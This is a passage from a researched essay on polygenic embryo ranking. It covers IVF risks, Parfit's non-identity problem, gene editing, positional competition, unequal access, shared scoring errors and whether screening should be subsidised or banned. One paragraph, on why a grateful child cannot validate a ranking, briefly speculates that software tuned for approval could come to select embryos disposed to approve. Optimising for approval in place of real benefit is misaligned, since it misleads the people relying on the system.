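Young, fertile couples would usually have more embryos to choose from, but they would have to take on all the expense and risks of IVF to get them. Polyakov and colleagues put the added risk to the child, which includes premature birth, birth defects and some rare cancers, at around 1 per cent. That is larger than the reduction in risk from selecting against type 1 diabetes (0.12 percentage points) or schizophrenia (half a point). Selection lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes by about 6 points, which is more than the added risk, but that disease usually appears in middle age and doctors can treat it, whereas a birth defect affects the child from the start.

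Polyakov concludes that couples who use IVF only for the scores reduce their chances of having a healthy baby. This is plausible for most healthy couples, though less certain than he suggests. Most children born through IVF have parents with fertility problems, and Capalbo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the treatment or the infertility causes the complications. If infertility causes most of them, a fertile couple's risk would be lower than the 1 per cent.

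The trade-off is different for fertile parents who already have a child with type 1 diabetes. In the case that Klausner and colleagues describe, selection lowers the next child's risk by 2.2 percentage points, about twice the risk that IVF might add. That couple already had five frozen embryos. For a similar couple who had not yet started treatment, the decision would be close, and would depend on how many embryos the woman was likely to produce and how she weighed a disease the family knows well against complications they may never have seen.

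## Whether a ranking can benefit or harm the child who is born

If type 1 diabetes runs in a family and the couple have five embryos, selection can lower their chance of having a child with the disease from about 4.5 to 2.2 per cent. It does this without changing any embryo's risk. The couple have a different child, whose risk was lower all along, so it is unclear whether that child gains anything from the ranking, or would lose anything if the parents ignored it.

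### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who chooses to have a baby. Because she is so young, she gives her child a bad start, though his life will still be worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Parfit thinks it would have been better if she had waited, but the following argument seems to show that there is nothing to object to:

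1. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, and would never have existed if the parents had conceived with a different pair.
2. So if the girl had waited, her actual child would never have existed.
3. His life is worth living, so existing is not worse for him than never existing.
4. So her choice was not worse for him. (Suppose that it was not worse for anyone else either.)
5. A choice is open to moral objection only if it is worse for somebody.
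6. So there is no moral objection to her choice.

Parfit called the difficulty of answering this argument the non-identity problem. It applies directly to embryo ranking. Suppose a couple have two embryos that are alike except that A carries a 10 per cent risk of diabetes and B a 7 per cent risk. The embryos come from different eggs and sperm, so they would become two different people, like any two siblings. If the couple choose B, its risk stays at 7 per cent, the same as if nobody had tested it.

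If 1,000 such couples all choose the lower-risk embryo, about 70 of their children will develop diabetes instead of 100, but nobody could identify thirty people who escaped the disease because of the ranking. If one couple chooses A and their son develops diabetes at fifty, he can't complain that they should have chosen B, because then he would never have existed.

If a couple have a child from each embryo, ranking the embryos changes only the order of the births. They can expect the same number of their children to develop diabetes whichever embryo they transfer first.

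### Comparing outcomes instead of people

Parfit argues that a choice can be objectionable even if it is worse for nobody. He proposes a same-number principle, Q, under which, if two outcomes would contain the same number of people, the worse outcome is the one whose people would be worse off. The couple will have one child either way, so Q gives them a reason to choose B. Procreative beneficence needs some principle of this kind, since it holds that parents should prefer one possible child to another.

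Teo describes an objection from the philosopher Peter Herissone-Kelly, who asks who is better off when the better embryo is chosen. The child from B gains no health from the choice, and the child from A would have lost his life. Parfit can reply that an outcome may be better without being better for anyone. He accepts the uncomfortable implication that it would have been better if the girl's actual child had never existed and another had lived instead. He believes he could accept this even if he were that child, because it doesn't mean that his life is bad or that his mother should regret having him.

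It is harder to explain why Q is true. One explanation is that people should bring about as much wellbeing as possible, whoever enjoys it. But then a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members flourish, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. He hoped for a wider theory that would support Q without this result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, the principle he proposed in a 2017 paper was not, on its own, such a theory. A couple choosing between A and B can use Q without that theory. But Q gives no guidance to couples who react to a worrying report by transferring no embryo, because their choice changes how many people will live.

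People who accept Q can still disagree about how much it matters. Parfit compares two medical programmes that would each prevent 1,000 cases of the same disability a year. The first treats women who are already pregnant, so it spares particular children. The second advises women to delay conception for two months, so different children are born. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile.

Wilkinson (2024), in *The Two-Tier Problem*, agrees about most public programmes but not about every choice. He imagines a doctor whose patient, Jack, will die of a genetic disorder at sixty. Treatment would give Jack one more year. The same money would let a couple select an embryo that would live to eighty instead of one that would die at sixty. Wilkinson suspects that many people would treat Jack, even though selection adds twenty years. He attributes this to the doctor's special duty to a patient,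 and thinks that a philanthropist with no connection to Jack should fund the selection. If he is right, a health service could simply count cases to compare embryo screening with other ways of preventing illness in people not yet conceived, but it could not use such a count to justify taking treatment away from patients already in its care.

### Harming "their child", whoever that is

Most parents would say that choosing embryo A would be worse for "our child". Räsänen (2023) argues in *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem* that they would be right. On the *de dicto* reading, "our child" means whichever child the couple have, rather than a particular person, as it would on the *de re* reading. That child would have a higher risk if they chose A.

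Räsänen borrows an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare, in which Tess, a safety officer, enforces a law that drivers wear seat belts. Fastening a belt takes a few seconds, and accidents depend on split-second timing, so most of the next year's victims are people who would otherwise have had no accident. The law was worse for them, but Tess has done her job well, because accident victims, whoever they turn out to be, now suffer milder injuries. Räsänen thinks parents have a similar responsibility towards their child, whoever that turns out to be, and that they wrong their child in this sense if they select an embryo that will be blind when they could have selected a sighted one.

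Parfit had already considered this reading and thought it was a play on words. A general who always makes sure his side wins sounds skilful, but he might do it by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. The philosopher David Boonin raised a similar problem using the example of a new doctor who can accept only half the people who apply to be his patients. If the doctor's duty were to make "my patients" as healthy as possible, whoever they are, he should turn away the sick, which is absurd.

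Räsänen replies with another case, in which a water inspector must send infected water to either a healthy district or a sickly one. He argues that she should spare the sickly residents, even though the healthy ones would lose more. He thinks choosing an embryo is more like this than the doctor's case, because it is about preventing harm rather than handing out benefits. But the inspector protects real people who would otherwise fall ill, since the residents of both districts exist whatever she does. Choosing embryo B looks uncomfortably like admitting only healthy patients, because it protects nobody.

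Even if this objection fails, the *de dicto* view implies little obligation for most couples. Räsänen says that parents choosing between slightly better and slightly worse eyesight for their child would have a reason to prefer the better but no obligation to choose it. The same seems true of a difference of three percentage points in the risk of diabetes.

Thaldar and Shozi (2020), in *Procreative Non-Maleficence*, give a legal argument that choosing an embryo can harm the child who is born. They cite a Johannesburg court's holding in a surrogacy case that none of a couple's embryos "can be legally equated with the child that is to be born". They infer that in law there is a single prospective child, and that an embryo is only the material from which the parents give that child a body. Choosing an embryo with a serious disease would then harm the same child who could have been healthy. This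 may work as a legal fiction, but it can't be literally true, because a couple can have two children from two embryos.

### Rights and minimum standards

Some philosophers agree that a wrong must have a victim but deny that the victim must be worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an airline agent who refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board, so the refusal saved the man's life, but the agent still wronged him. David Velleman argues that a parent can likewise wrong a child who is glad to be alive, because children have a right to be born into good enough circumstances.

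Parfit argues against such rights by citing a letter to *The Times*. A British politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, and a man whose mother had been fourteen when he was born wrote to protest. He said his early years had been hard, but his life was now well worth living. Parfit says that if the man had a right to an older mother, he would obviously waive it. Velleman answers that being glad to be born doesn't waive the right. The airline case supports Velleman, since the passenger could be very glad that he missed the flight without forgiving the agent.

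Courts have ruled inconsistently on claims by disabled children whose parents, with better medical advice, would have had a different child. Most courts have rejected such claims, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But Wilkinson describes a recent British case in which a child born with spina bifida sued a doctor for failing to advise the mother to take folate before conceiving. The court found the doctor negligent, although everyone accepted that proper advice would have delayed conception, so the claimant would never have been born.

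For polygenic ranking, the larger problem is where to set the minimum standard. A 10 per cent risk of diabetes is ordinary, and a child with that risk does not fall below any plausible minimum. If the minimum were high enough to rule out embryo A, almost everyone alive could claim that their parents had wronged them. So a minimum standard can explain what would be wrong with choosing an embryo that faces a devastating childhood disease, but it gives no guidance on most of the choices in a polygenic report.

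Teo, who wants parents to select the child likely to suffer least, tries to extend the objection to smaller differences. He argues that every life includes some suffering and that nobody consents to being born. He adds that an illness can be bad enough to count against starting a life, even if a life with it is worth continuing. That distinction is sensible for Huntington's disease, but it doesn't give the man from embryo A much of a complaint about his diabetes, because his parents could have avoided it only by having a different child.

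### Accepting that nobody is wronged

Boonin accepts the argument's conclusion and thinks people resist it out of habit. When someone's choice leaves another person badly off, it has usually made him worse off, and people carry their disapproval over to the rare cases where it hasn't. Alonso and Savulescu (2021), in *He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment and the non-identity problem*, recount an analogy Boonin uses to make the conclusion easier to accept. Peter receives an unexpected fifty dollars and learns that Oxfam could save a child's life with it, but he spends it on dinner and a film. Most people don't think he has acted wrongly, even though a better outcome was available.

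The conclusion is much harder to accept in a case invented by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A couple sign a $50,000 contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. Without the contract they would have had a different child or none, and the slave's life is just worth living. The contract is worse for no one, so nobody can object to it if a choice is objectionable only when it is worse for someone. Most philosophers would reject that principle rather than accept the contract.

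The conclusion is much easier to accept in the case of embryos A and B. Few people would condemn a couple for picking A because they preferred its photograph. The couple could still have good reasons to choose B, such as sparing themselves worry or sparing a sibling the work of caring for a sick relative. If Boonin is right, they just couldn't claim to be choosing B for the child's sake.

### Effects that fall on one particular child

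Some effects of screening do not raise the non-identity problem, because the same child could have developed from the same embryo without them.

A biopsy can harm the child who is born if the couple would have transferred the same embryo anyway. The laboratory takes cells from an embryo that already exists, so any damage, including any added risk of premature birth, affects the child that embryo becomes. The case is less clear if the results led the couple to transfer embryo B instead of embryo A, because a child injured by the biopsy would not have been born without it.

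The general risks of IVF mostly fail the test of making a particular child worse off. Cohn and colleagues quote a warning that a child born through IVF purely for screening may have a less healthy life than "a naturally conceived individual", but that individual would have been a different child. The warning therefore compares two possible children, just as the case for choosing embryo B does, though parents can still reasonably treat it as a reason not to start IVF. Critics who dismiss the benefit of selection because it helps no particular child must also discount most of the harm of IVF to the child.

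Parents' expectations can clearly benefit or harm the child who is born. If parents chose an embryo for its high predicted intelligence and then push the child through school, the same child could have had parents who never saw the score. Several papers in Cohn and colleagues' review predict that such children will feel pressure to live up to a prediction, or suspect that their parents' love depends on it. Others expect parents who were promised good health to find a diagnosis harder to bear, and to blame themselves. These predictions are plausible, but the first children born after polygenic screening are still young, and parents who did not use screening also push their children. Knowing the scores might help some children. Parents who learn that their daughter has a raised risk of type 1 diabetes may recognise the first symptoms sooner, which would benefit her.

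Loss of genetic privacy can also harm the child. The same child could have existed without a company holding a file on her genome, so she can object to the file in a way that she can't object to her parents' choice of embryo. Cohn and colleagues note that she might instead claim a right to see the file, so companies could let her decide about it as an adult.

### Selection and gene editing

If a clinic could edit embryo A so that its risk of diabetes fell from 10 to 7 per cent, the child would have a lower risk than he would otherwise have had. Selecting embryo B instead leads to a child with the same 7 per cent risk, but it lowers no child's risk. Alonso and Savulescu illustrate the difference with deafness. Parents who select a deaf embryo give that child the only life it could have had, but parents who delete the genes for normal hearing from an embryo harm the child, much as if they had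 cut her auditory nerves after birth.

An editing experiment can also determine whether a child exists. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins, Lulu and Nana, whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. If the editing causes cancer, the twins could say that he should have left their embryos alone. But their parents could not afford IVF, and He Jiankui paid for it as part of the experiment. Without the experiment, the twins would almost certainly not exist. Thomas Douglas and Katrien Devolder, quoted in *Heritable human genome editing*, make the same point about benefits. If a clinic creates an embryo in order to edit it, and we treat creating and editing it as a single act, it is hard to say that the act benefits the child except by giving it life.

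Wilkinson explains that whether the editing benefited or harmed Lulu and Nana depends on what it is compared with. Without it, they would most probably never have existed. The other comparison is with what would have happened if He Jiankui had left the embryos unedited once they were created. Alonso and Savulescu suspect that this second comparison is artificial, since nobody would have made these embryos only to leave them unedited. Yet they also condemn a clinic that would create a hearing embryo and then deafen it at the parents' request, even if the embryo would not otherwise have existed. The second comparison explains what the clinic does wrong, so it should apply to He Jiankui as well.

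Editing can therefore benefit a particular child in a way that selection can't, but it can also harm that child more. Wilkinson thinks this could give parents a stronger reason to choose editing where it is safe and to prefer selection where the risks are unknown.

### Why a grateful child can't show that the ranking was right

People who build a product can usually learn whether it serves its users by asking them, but this doesn't work for embryo ranking. The child can't give an opinion before the transfer, and by the time she can, the ranking has already helped determine that she was born rather than a child from another embryo.

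People's gladness at being alive does not show that the ranking used to select them was good. Suppose a company interviews 1,000 adults whom it ranked first as embryos, and 980 say they are glad that their parents chose them. If a software error had reversed every list, so that each couple transferred the embryo with the highest risk, nearly all of those children would presumably have been glad to live too, and the company would have reported much the same figure. Similarly, the man who wrote to *The Times* was right to be glad of his life, but his gladness did not show that fourteen is a good age to become a mother.

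Parents' satisfaction is also weak evidence of whether the embryos were ranked correctly, because parents will usually love whichever child they have. Parfit points out that a mother who loves her actual child can reasonably have no regrets about having him, even if another child would have had a better life.

This matters for alignment because developers often adjust software until users approve of the results. A ranking adjusted this way could come to favour embryos with a genetic tendency to be content or to agree with their parents, which would raise approval by selecting people who approve easily.

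The children's answers are still worth having. If many of them said they wished they had never been born, that would be strong evidence against the ranking. Their complaints about pressure or privacy would also count, since their parents or the company could have treated them differently. Researchers could also learn something about the order itself by comparing the health and life satisfaction of children whose parents transferred embryos in ranked order with those of children whose parents transferred them in random order. This would compare different people, as Parfit's principle requires, without asking anyone to judge whether their own existence was a good idea.

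### What people think when they hear the argument

Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2019), in *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, surveyed 763 people through the online magazine *Aeon*. The main question was about the Zika virus, which can cause brain damage in a fetus. Participants chose between funding mosquito repellent, which would protect particular children, and contraception, which would let women delay pregnancy and have different children later. At first, 52 per cent preferred repellent and 37 per cent contraception. After the researchers explained the non-identity problem, the average answer moved only slightly towards repellent, mostly because some supporters of contraception became neutral.

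When participants gave their reasons, 135 mentioned non-identity, and 116 of those said that it had not affected their answer. Far more cared about effectiveness or women's reproductive freedom. Participants were evenly split over whether the fourteen-year-old mother in Parfit's example had acted wrongly or harmed her child, though they leaned towards thinking that the child could blame her. They were much surer that using up natural resources would harm future generations, even though that choice would also change who is born. Many of them therefore either misunderstood the argument or thought that a choice can harm people without making them worse off.

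The survey also described a couple with two IVF embryos and a test for disability. On average across three conditions, 41 per cent wanted doctors to tell the couple about the test and let them decide. Another 26 per cent wanted doctors to test the embryos and advise against transferring an affected one. Participants were more willing to intervene over microcephaly, an abnormally small head that often goes with intellectual disability, than over deafness or a low-normal IQ. Their judgements apparently depended on how severe the condition was, although the philosophical argument applies equally to all three.

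The participants were not typical of the public. Half had a graduate degree, a fifth had already read about the problem, and another 550 people had started the survey without finishing it. Some participants also seem not to have believed the instruction that both Zika programmes would work equally well. Liaw (2024), in *An analysis of different concepts of "identity"*, knew of no other study of public opinion on non-identity, though the same team had run a smaller one first. The results suggest that the argument rarely changes educated readers' minds. They can't show that those readers are right, since people can be unmoved by an argument they can't answer.

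### What evidence could settle

Researchers could measure quite directly how screening affects a particular child. Couples could agree in advance that, after the embryo is transferred, the clinic will give the full report to a random half of them and withhold it from the rest. Random assignment at that point can't affect which child is born. If the informed parents were more demanding or more anxious ten years later, knowing the scores would be the likely cause. Biopsy damage is easiest to study in couples who have a single embryo and will transfer it whatever the test shows, because the test can't change which child is born.

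No study of this kind could show whether the couple in the original example should choose embryo B for the child's sake. Even if geneticists knew for certain that the child from A would develop diabetes at fifty and the child from B never would, Parfit would still think that the couple had a reason to choose B, and Boonin would still think that choosing A wronged nobody. Companies can describe their product accurately without resolving that disagreement. They could say that a ranking helps a couple choose an embryo with a lower risk, and stop saying that it lowers their child's risk.

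## What many private choices do to everyone else

A couple who rank their embryos may affect people outside the family, such as the children who will compete with theirs for university places, or the taxpayers who would have paid to treat their child's diabetes. Economists call these effects externalities. One family's effect on everyone else is tiny, so the total effect depends heavily on how many families use rankings.

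### How many families it would take

Suppose 2 per cent of births follow IVF, a tenth of those couples use a ranking, and each child gains 2.5 IQ points. The average for all children born that year rises by

$$0.02 \times 0.10 \times 2.5 = 0.005 \text{ points}$$

In the United States, IVF is now slightly more common than that. ASRM's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026) reports 100,158 American IVF babies in 2024. HealthDay's *Fertility rate decreased 1 percent from 2023 to 2024* (2025) gives 3,628,934 births that year, so IVF accounted for 2.8 per cent of them. HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026) puts the British share at 3.2 per cent. In Spain, over 10 per cent of births follow assisted reproduction, according to Vazquez's *Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel* (2026).

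Far fewer than a tenth of IVF couples use polygenic rankings. The companies count at most hundreds of screened babies in total. Even 300 in a single year would be 0.3 per cent of American IVF births, and many of the parents who used screening wanted lower disease risks, not a higher IQ.

| Scenario | Births after IVF | IVF couples who rank by IQ | Gain per child | Rise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
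| United States, generous estimate for today | 2.8% | 0.3% | 2.5 | 0.0002 |
| United States, a tenth of IVF couples | 2.8% | 10% | 2.5 | 0.007 |
| Spain, a tenth of IVF couples | 10% | 10% | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| United States, all IVF couples | 2.8% | 100% | 2.5 | 0.07 |
| A fifth of all births, 100 embryos per couple | 20% | 100% | 8.6 | 1.7 |

Nobody could detect a rise of 0.007 points. Even if psychologists tested every American child born in two different years, chance alone would typically make the averages differ by about 0.01 points.

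If ranking adds 2.5 points per child, 40 per cent of all children would have to come from ranked embryos to raise the average by one point. The share of British children born through IVF rose from 1.4 to 3.2 per cent between 2004 and 2024, and at the same compound rate it would take about sixty more years to reach 40 per cent. CDC's *Births in the United States, 2024* reports that birth rates fell among women under 35 and rose among those aged 40 to 44. Later motherhood may increase demand for IVF, but women in their forties usually have few embryos to rank.

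Price is one obstacle to faster growth. USAFacts' *How many IVF babies are born in the US?* gives a cost of $15,000 to $20,000 per cycle and an average of 2.5 cycles before a viable pregnancy, or roughly $37,500 to $50,000 in all. Even if IVF were free, the injections and surgery would put off many fertile couples.

Eggs grown from other cells could remove both obstacles. In June 2026 the company Conception announced in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* that it had turned blood cells into stem cells and then into immature human eggs. Vazquez describes preliminary work that made fertilisable eggs from skin cells using the technique that cloned Dolly the sheep. Neither method is ready for patients, and *Female Reproductive System Assembloids in Health and Disease* says nobody has yet grown fully functional human eggs or sperm from stem cells. If such eggs eventually gave each couple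 100 usable embryos, the expected gain at the accuracy of Herasight's current score would be about 8.6 points, even if half of transfers failed. Katie Hasson of the Center for Genetics and Society told NPR that she fears "mass-produced, genetically enhanced people". Ordinary IVF can't produce anything like that, but cheap eggs might make it more feasible.

Effects could appear in some places much sooner than nationally. USAFacts reports that IVF and similar treatments accounted for 7.3 per cent of births in Washington, DC, in 2022, compared with 0.8 per cent in Alabama. A few expensive schools in Washington could have a noticeable number of pupils who were selected as embryos while the national average for the selected traits hardly changed.

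So far, researchers have observed who gets IVF, how well scores predict traits in different populations, and which genetic scores are associated with having more children. Nobody has measured an effect of embryo ranking on people outside the family, so claims about such effects rest on models or analogies. A genetic divide between rich and poor could arise only if selection works, which Polyakov and colleagues say any discussion of social effects has to assume. Stigma and wasted spending don't depend on that assumption, because people can look down on unselected children, or pay to keep up with selected ones, based on a score that predicts nothing.

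### Competing for the same places

A positional good is an advantage worth having only if others have less of it. *The Ethics of Genetic Enhancement* gives height as an example, since not everyone can be tall, and contrasts it with a healthy heart, whose value doesn't depend on how many other people have one.

Suppose two children compete for one university place, worth $200,000 to the family that gets it, and the child with the higher IQ wins. Without screening, each family has an even chance, worth $100,000 on average. Both families already have embryos and can buy a ranking for $6,000, about what Nucleus charges for a batch. If only one family screens and its child gains 2.5 IQ points, that child's chance of winning rises only to about 55 per cent, because children's IQs usually differ by much more than that.

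| | Family B doesn't screen | Family B screens |
|---|---|---|
| Family A doesn't screen | A: $100,000; B: $100,000 | A: $90,000; B: $104,000 |
| Family A screens | A: $104,000; B: $90,000 | A: $94,000; B: $94,000 |

Families A and B each do better by screening, whatever the other does. But if both screen, each child still has an even chance, and each family has spent $6,000 for nothing. Two families could avoid this by agreeing not to screen, but millions of strangers can't make such an agreement.

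This result follows only if the place is worth more than $120,000, since a five-percentage-point better chance of anything less wouldn't repay $6,000. Fertile couples would also have to pay for IVF. Nucleus sells IVF and screening together for about $40,000 (D'Agostino, 2026, *Optimized Offspring*). At that price, the place would have to be worth more than $800,000, so competition alone gives few couples a good reason to start IVF today.

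They might start anyway if they believed the gain was larger. Martschenko and Trejo, in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, warn of a "genetic arms race" and quote Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, on the appeal of a test that gives a child a "three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". If MIT took everyone in the top 1 per cent for IQ, tripling a child's chance would require about 6.7 extra IQ points. If every applicant's parents had used the test, nobody's chance would triple, because MIT has a limited number of places.

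If family A lowers its child's risk of heart disease, family B's child is no worse off, so both families can gain by screening. Intelligence is partly positional, because a clever child may take a university place from someone else, but she may also become a better doctor, which is good for her patients. *Effects of Genetic Propensity for Education on Labor Market and Health Trajectories* (2026) studies how genetic scores for education relate to income over a working life. Its results don't show exactly how much of the income difference comes from sorting into different jobs and how much from higher pay within the same job. This matters because a worker who gets a better-paid job may only have displaced another applicant, while one who does the same job better adds something new.

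Sparrow (2015) argues in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* that if enhancements improved quickly, each group of enhanced young people would soon face stronger competitors from the next, and some might be obsolete by their early twenties. Embryo selection is improving too slowly for that, since the expected gain from selecting among five embryos has grown by only about two IQ points since 2019. Sparrow's argument could still apply to a much more powerful technology.

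### Who gets access, and what their grandchildren inherit

HFEA reports that the National Health Service (NHS) funded 28 per cent of Britain's IVF cycles in 2024, down from 35 per cent in 2019. The 2024 share was 54 per cent in Scotland and 25 per cent in England, where it ranged from 51 per cent in the North East to 20 per cent in the South West and East Midlands. Access to rankings would presumably be at least as uneven, since couples need IVF to have embryos to rank.

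Treatment also succeeds less often for Black patients. In Britain, a transferred embryo led to a birth for 36 per cent of White patients aged 18 to 37 and 30 per cent of Black patients. HFEA can't explain the gap, but it means that Black couples would more often have to use a lower-ranked embryo. With five embryos and Herasight's score, the expected gain would be about 1.8 IQ points at the White success rate and 1.5 at the Black rate. The score also has only about two-thirds of its usual effect in African American children, which would reduce the 1.5 to about 1. This estimate is rough because it combines data from British clinics with data on American children, but it suggests that Black couples would gain less than White couples from the same spending.

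The worry about inheritance is that selected families will pull further ahead with each generation. Cohn and colleagues quote a prediction of "permanent stratification of mankind into two classes". Whether that happens depends on whom the selected children marry. A child receives half of each parent's genetic advantage, and the parents can then add 2.5 points by selecting again:

| Generation | Advantage if partners come from unselected families | Advantage if partners come from families that have always selected |
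|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 10.0 |

The advantage levels off at 5 points and is shared with other families if selected people marry outsiders, but it keeps growing if they marry only one another. Martschenko and Trejo suggest that selected people might seek selected spouses, but nobody can test this yet because the oldest of them are still small children. Even if selected people married only one another for four generations, or about a century, a random unselected person would outscore a random selected one almost a third of the time. These projections also depend on every generation paying for IVF and on the scores never losing accuracy. A permanent genetic upper class is therefore very unlikely at current gains, though it would be a more serious possibility if each couple had a hundred embryos.

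Defenders reply that wealthy parents already buy their children advantages through schooling. *Sources of Inequality at Birth* (Biroli, Martin-Bassols and colleagues, 2026) analysed three studies of older adults, two American and one English. A rise of one standard deviation in the polygenic score for education was associated with 0.21 standard deviations more education, compared with 0.34 for the same rise in parents' social status. Choosing among five embryos, with half of transfers failing, would raise the score by about 0.47 standard deviations and education by about 0.10. This gain in education is less than a third of the difference associated with one standard deviation of parental status, and is probably an overestimate because the study compared unrelated people.

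Biroli and colleagues also found no sizeable interaction between genes and family status in any of 45 traits. A high score went with about as much extra education in poor families as in rich ones, so a rich child with a selected score would simply have both advantages. The comparison with schooling shows that genetic selection would add fairly little to existing inequality, but not that the addition would be fair. People who object to expensive private schools can consistently object to genetic selection too.

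### Services and stigma for disabled people

Embryo selection could also leave disabled people materially worse off, whatever message it sends. If fewer people have a condition, governments might close specialist clinics, companies might see less profit in developing treatments, and families might have fewer others to campaign with.

This is unlikely for common conditions in the near future. If every American IVF couple had five embryos and halved their child's risk of schizophrenia by choosing the one with the lowest risk, the country would have about 1.4 per cent fewer new cases. Changes in health budgets would matter far more to people with schizophrenia. Single-gene testing could shrink a small patient group much more, because it can prevent nearly every case among the couples who use it.

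If cases fell mainly among wealthy families, the political effect could be larger, because officials tend to listen to wealthy parents. Those parents might stop lobbying for better care if they came to see schizophrenia as something that happens to other people's children. But a health service with fewer patients could also spend more on each. Nobody has good evidence about which outcome is more likely.

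Stigma depends less directly on how many people buy the test, because far more people see the advertisements. Several papers in the review by Cohn and colleagues predict that people will blame parents for conditions that embryos can be screened for, or will discriminate against those whose parents did not screen. One notes that biological explanations of mental illness have not reduced social exclusion, which counts against the hope that more genetic information will make people kinder. Another argues from a feminist perspective that screening makes women responsible for problems that society should help to solve. Researchers could check whether stigma is growing by repeating surveys of public attitudes in places where the companies advertise and places where they don't.

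### What selection can remove from the gene pool

Embryo selection works with combinations of genes that the parents already have, so it can't add a variant that neither parent carries. It removes common variants from the population extremely slowly, because each one has so little influence on the score.

Suppose a score uses 10,000 variants of equal weight, and half of all copies in the population are the favoured version. Choosing among five embryos, with half of transfers failing, would raise the favoured share among the selected children from 50 per cent to about 50.17 per cent. If every couple in the world did this for ten generations, the share would reach only about 52 per cent. These small changes add up across the 10,000 variants, so the trait could shift considerably while nearly all of the genetic diversity behind it remained.

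Rare variants with large effects are easier to eliminate. Screening can end the transmission of Huntington's disease in a family, though new mutations will occasionally cause it in others. Recessive diseases, which require a faulty copy of the gene from each parent, are harder to remove this way. If 1 per cent of all copies of a gene are faulty, about 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Healthy carriers have 99 per cent of the faulty copies, so rejecting every affected embryo would leave nearly all those copies in the population.

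Some papers in the review by Cohn and colleagues raise the concern that selecting against bipolar disorder or autism would also reduce creativity. This would be an externality, because people outside the family can enjoy a composer's music without living with the illness. Geneticists don't know which variants the disorders and creativity share, so the size of the loss is unknown, but it would be negligible at current levels of use.

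The gene pool is changing even without embryo selection. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* finds that people whose polygenic scores are associated with lower earnings and less education tend to have more children. The pattern is strongest among people with low incomes and little schooling, and it reverses among mothers aged 22 and over. This is one of the few observed facts in the debate about diversity. It means a ban would not keep the gene pool as it is, though it doesn't show that embryo selection is harmless.

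### When every ranking makes the same mistake

Each polygenic score contains errors. If the errors are unrelated from one family to the next, some children end up at slightly higher risk than they should and others at slightly lower risk, and the total number of cases hardly changes. But the companies rely heavily on the same data, especially UK Biobank, so a mistaken weight in one company's score may well appear in the others.

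Suppose 10,000 families use rankings, and an error changes each child's risk of some disease by half a percentage point. If the direction is random for each family, the changes nearly cancel, and the expected total shifts by less than one case. If the same error raises the risk for every child, there will be about 50 extra cases. More generally, if each of *N* families has an error with standard deviation *σ*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two families' errors, the standard deviation of the average error is

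$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

As more families join, the average error shrinks towards zero if *ρ* is 0, but never falls below about 71 per cent of *σ* if *ρ* is 0.5.

Fifty extra cases would be hard to notice. If 10 per cent of people get the disease anyway, about 1,000 of 10,000 children would develop it, and chance could easily move that number by 30 in either direction. For a disease of old age, the evidence would also arrive decades after the error had spread. The one advantage of a shared error is that, once somebody finds it, a single correction fixes it for every later family.

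Image-based ranking could spread an error faster because clinics are adopting AI quickly. Chang reports that the share of IVF professionals using AI of any kind rose from 24.8 per cent in 2022 to 53.2 per cent in 2025. If half of American IVF births followed one program's ranking, and it favoured boys enough to raise their share among those births by five percentage points, about 2,500 families a year would have a boy instead of a girl without knowing that the ranking had caused it. The iDAScore trial was too small to rule out a bias of this size. Polygenic rankings by total disease risk could instead favour girls. Both biases would be easy to find if clinics published the sex of the embryos they ranked first.

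Independent data are the best protection against shared errors. A company that trained on a Japanese or Nigerian biobank would still make mistakes, but they would be less likely to match other companies' mistakes. Its scores would also work better for families whom current scores serve badly.

### Benefits to other people

Private choices can also benefit other people. *Polygenic risk scoring of human embryos*, a study of media coverage, found that 71.2 per cent of articles discussed effects on society. Some articles predicted lower social costs, a stronger economy and better use of medical resources.

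Lower medical costs are the most plausible of these, but they would take decades to appear. If 1,000 couples each lowered their child's risk of type 2 diabetes from 20 to 14 per cent, there would be about 60 fewer cases. If each case costs a health service $100,000, the saving would be $6 million, most of it about fifty years later. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, that is worth about $1.4 million today, or $1,400 per couple, less than half the $3,250 that Genomic Prediction charged for the test. Preventing other diseases would save more, although people who live longer also draw pensions and need care in old age. The health service probably wouldn't recover its money, so the main argument for public funding has to be the benefit to the people who stay healthy.

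Selecting for intelligence might benefit other people through inventions, better medical care and higher tax payments. A small rise in average IQ causes a larger proportional rise in the number of people with very high IQs. Among 10,000 children, about 14 would normally have an IQ above 145, and raising the average by 2.5 points would increase that to about 23. If one of the extra nine made an important discovery, the benefit to strangers could exceed everything the families gained. But this assumes that the polygenic score predicts intelligence as well among exceptionally able people as it does near the average, and sibling studies include too few exceptionally able people to show whether it does.

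### Subsidy instead of prohibition

Supporters of embryo screening propose to deal with unequal access as societies dealt with unequal schooling, by making the service free rather than closing it down. A ban would take the benefit away from everyone who obeyed it, while wealthy couples could still travel or send their embryos' data abroad. A subsidy would give poorer couples the same choice as wealthy ones.

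The test would be fairly cheap to subsidise. At $3,250 each, tests for the roughly 100,000 American IVF births a year would cost about $325 million, plus the cost of testing embryos for couples who never have a baby. But this subsidy would help only people who can already afford IVF. Providing IVF and the test for every American birth would cost at least $66 billion a year, even if one cycle always worked. Cohn and colleagues report that public provision is unlikely in the foreseeable future, because money is short, the benefit is uncertain and the scores work poorly for many populations. A government that is cutting back on IVF for infertile couples is unlikely to offer it to fertile ones.

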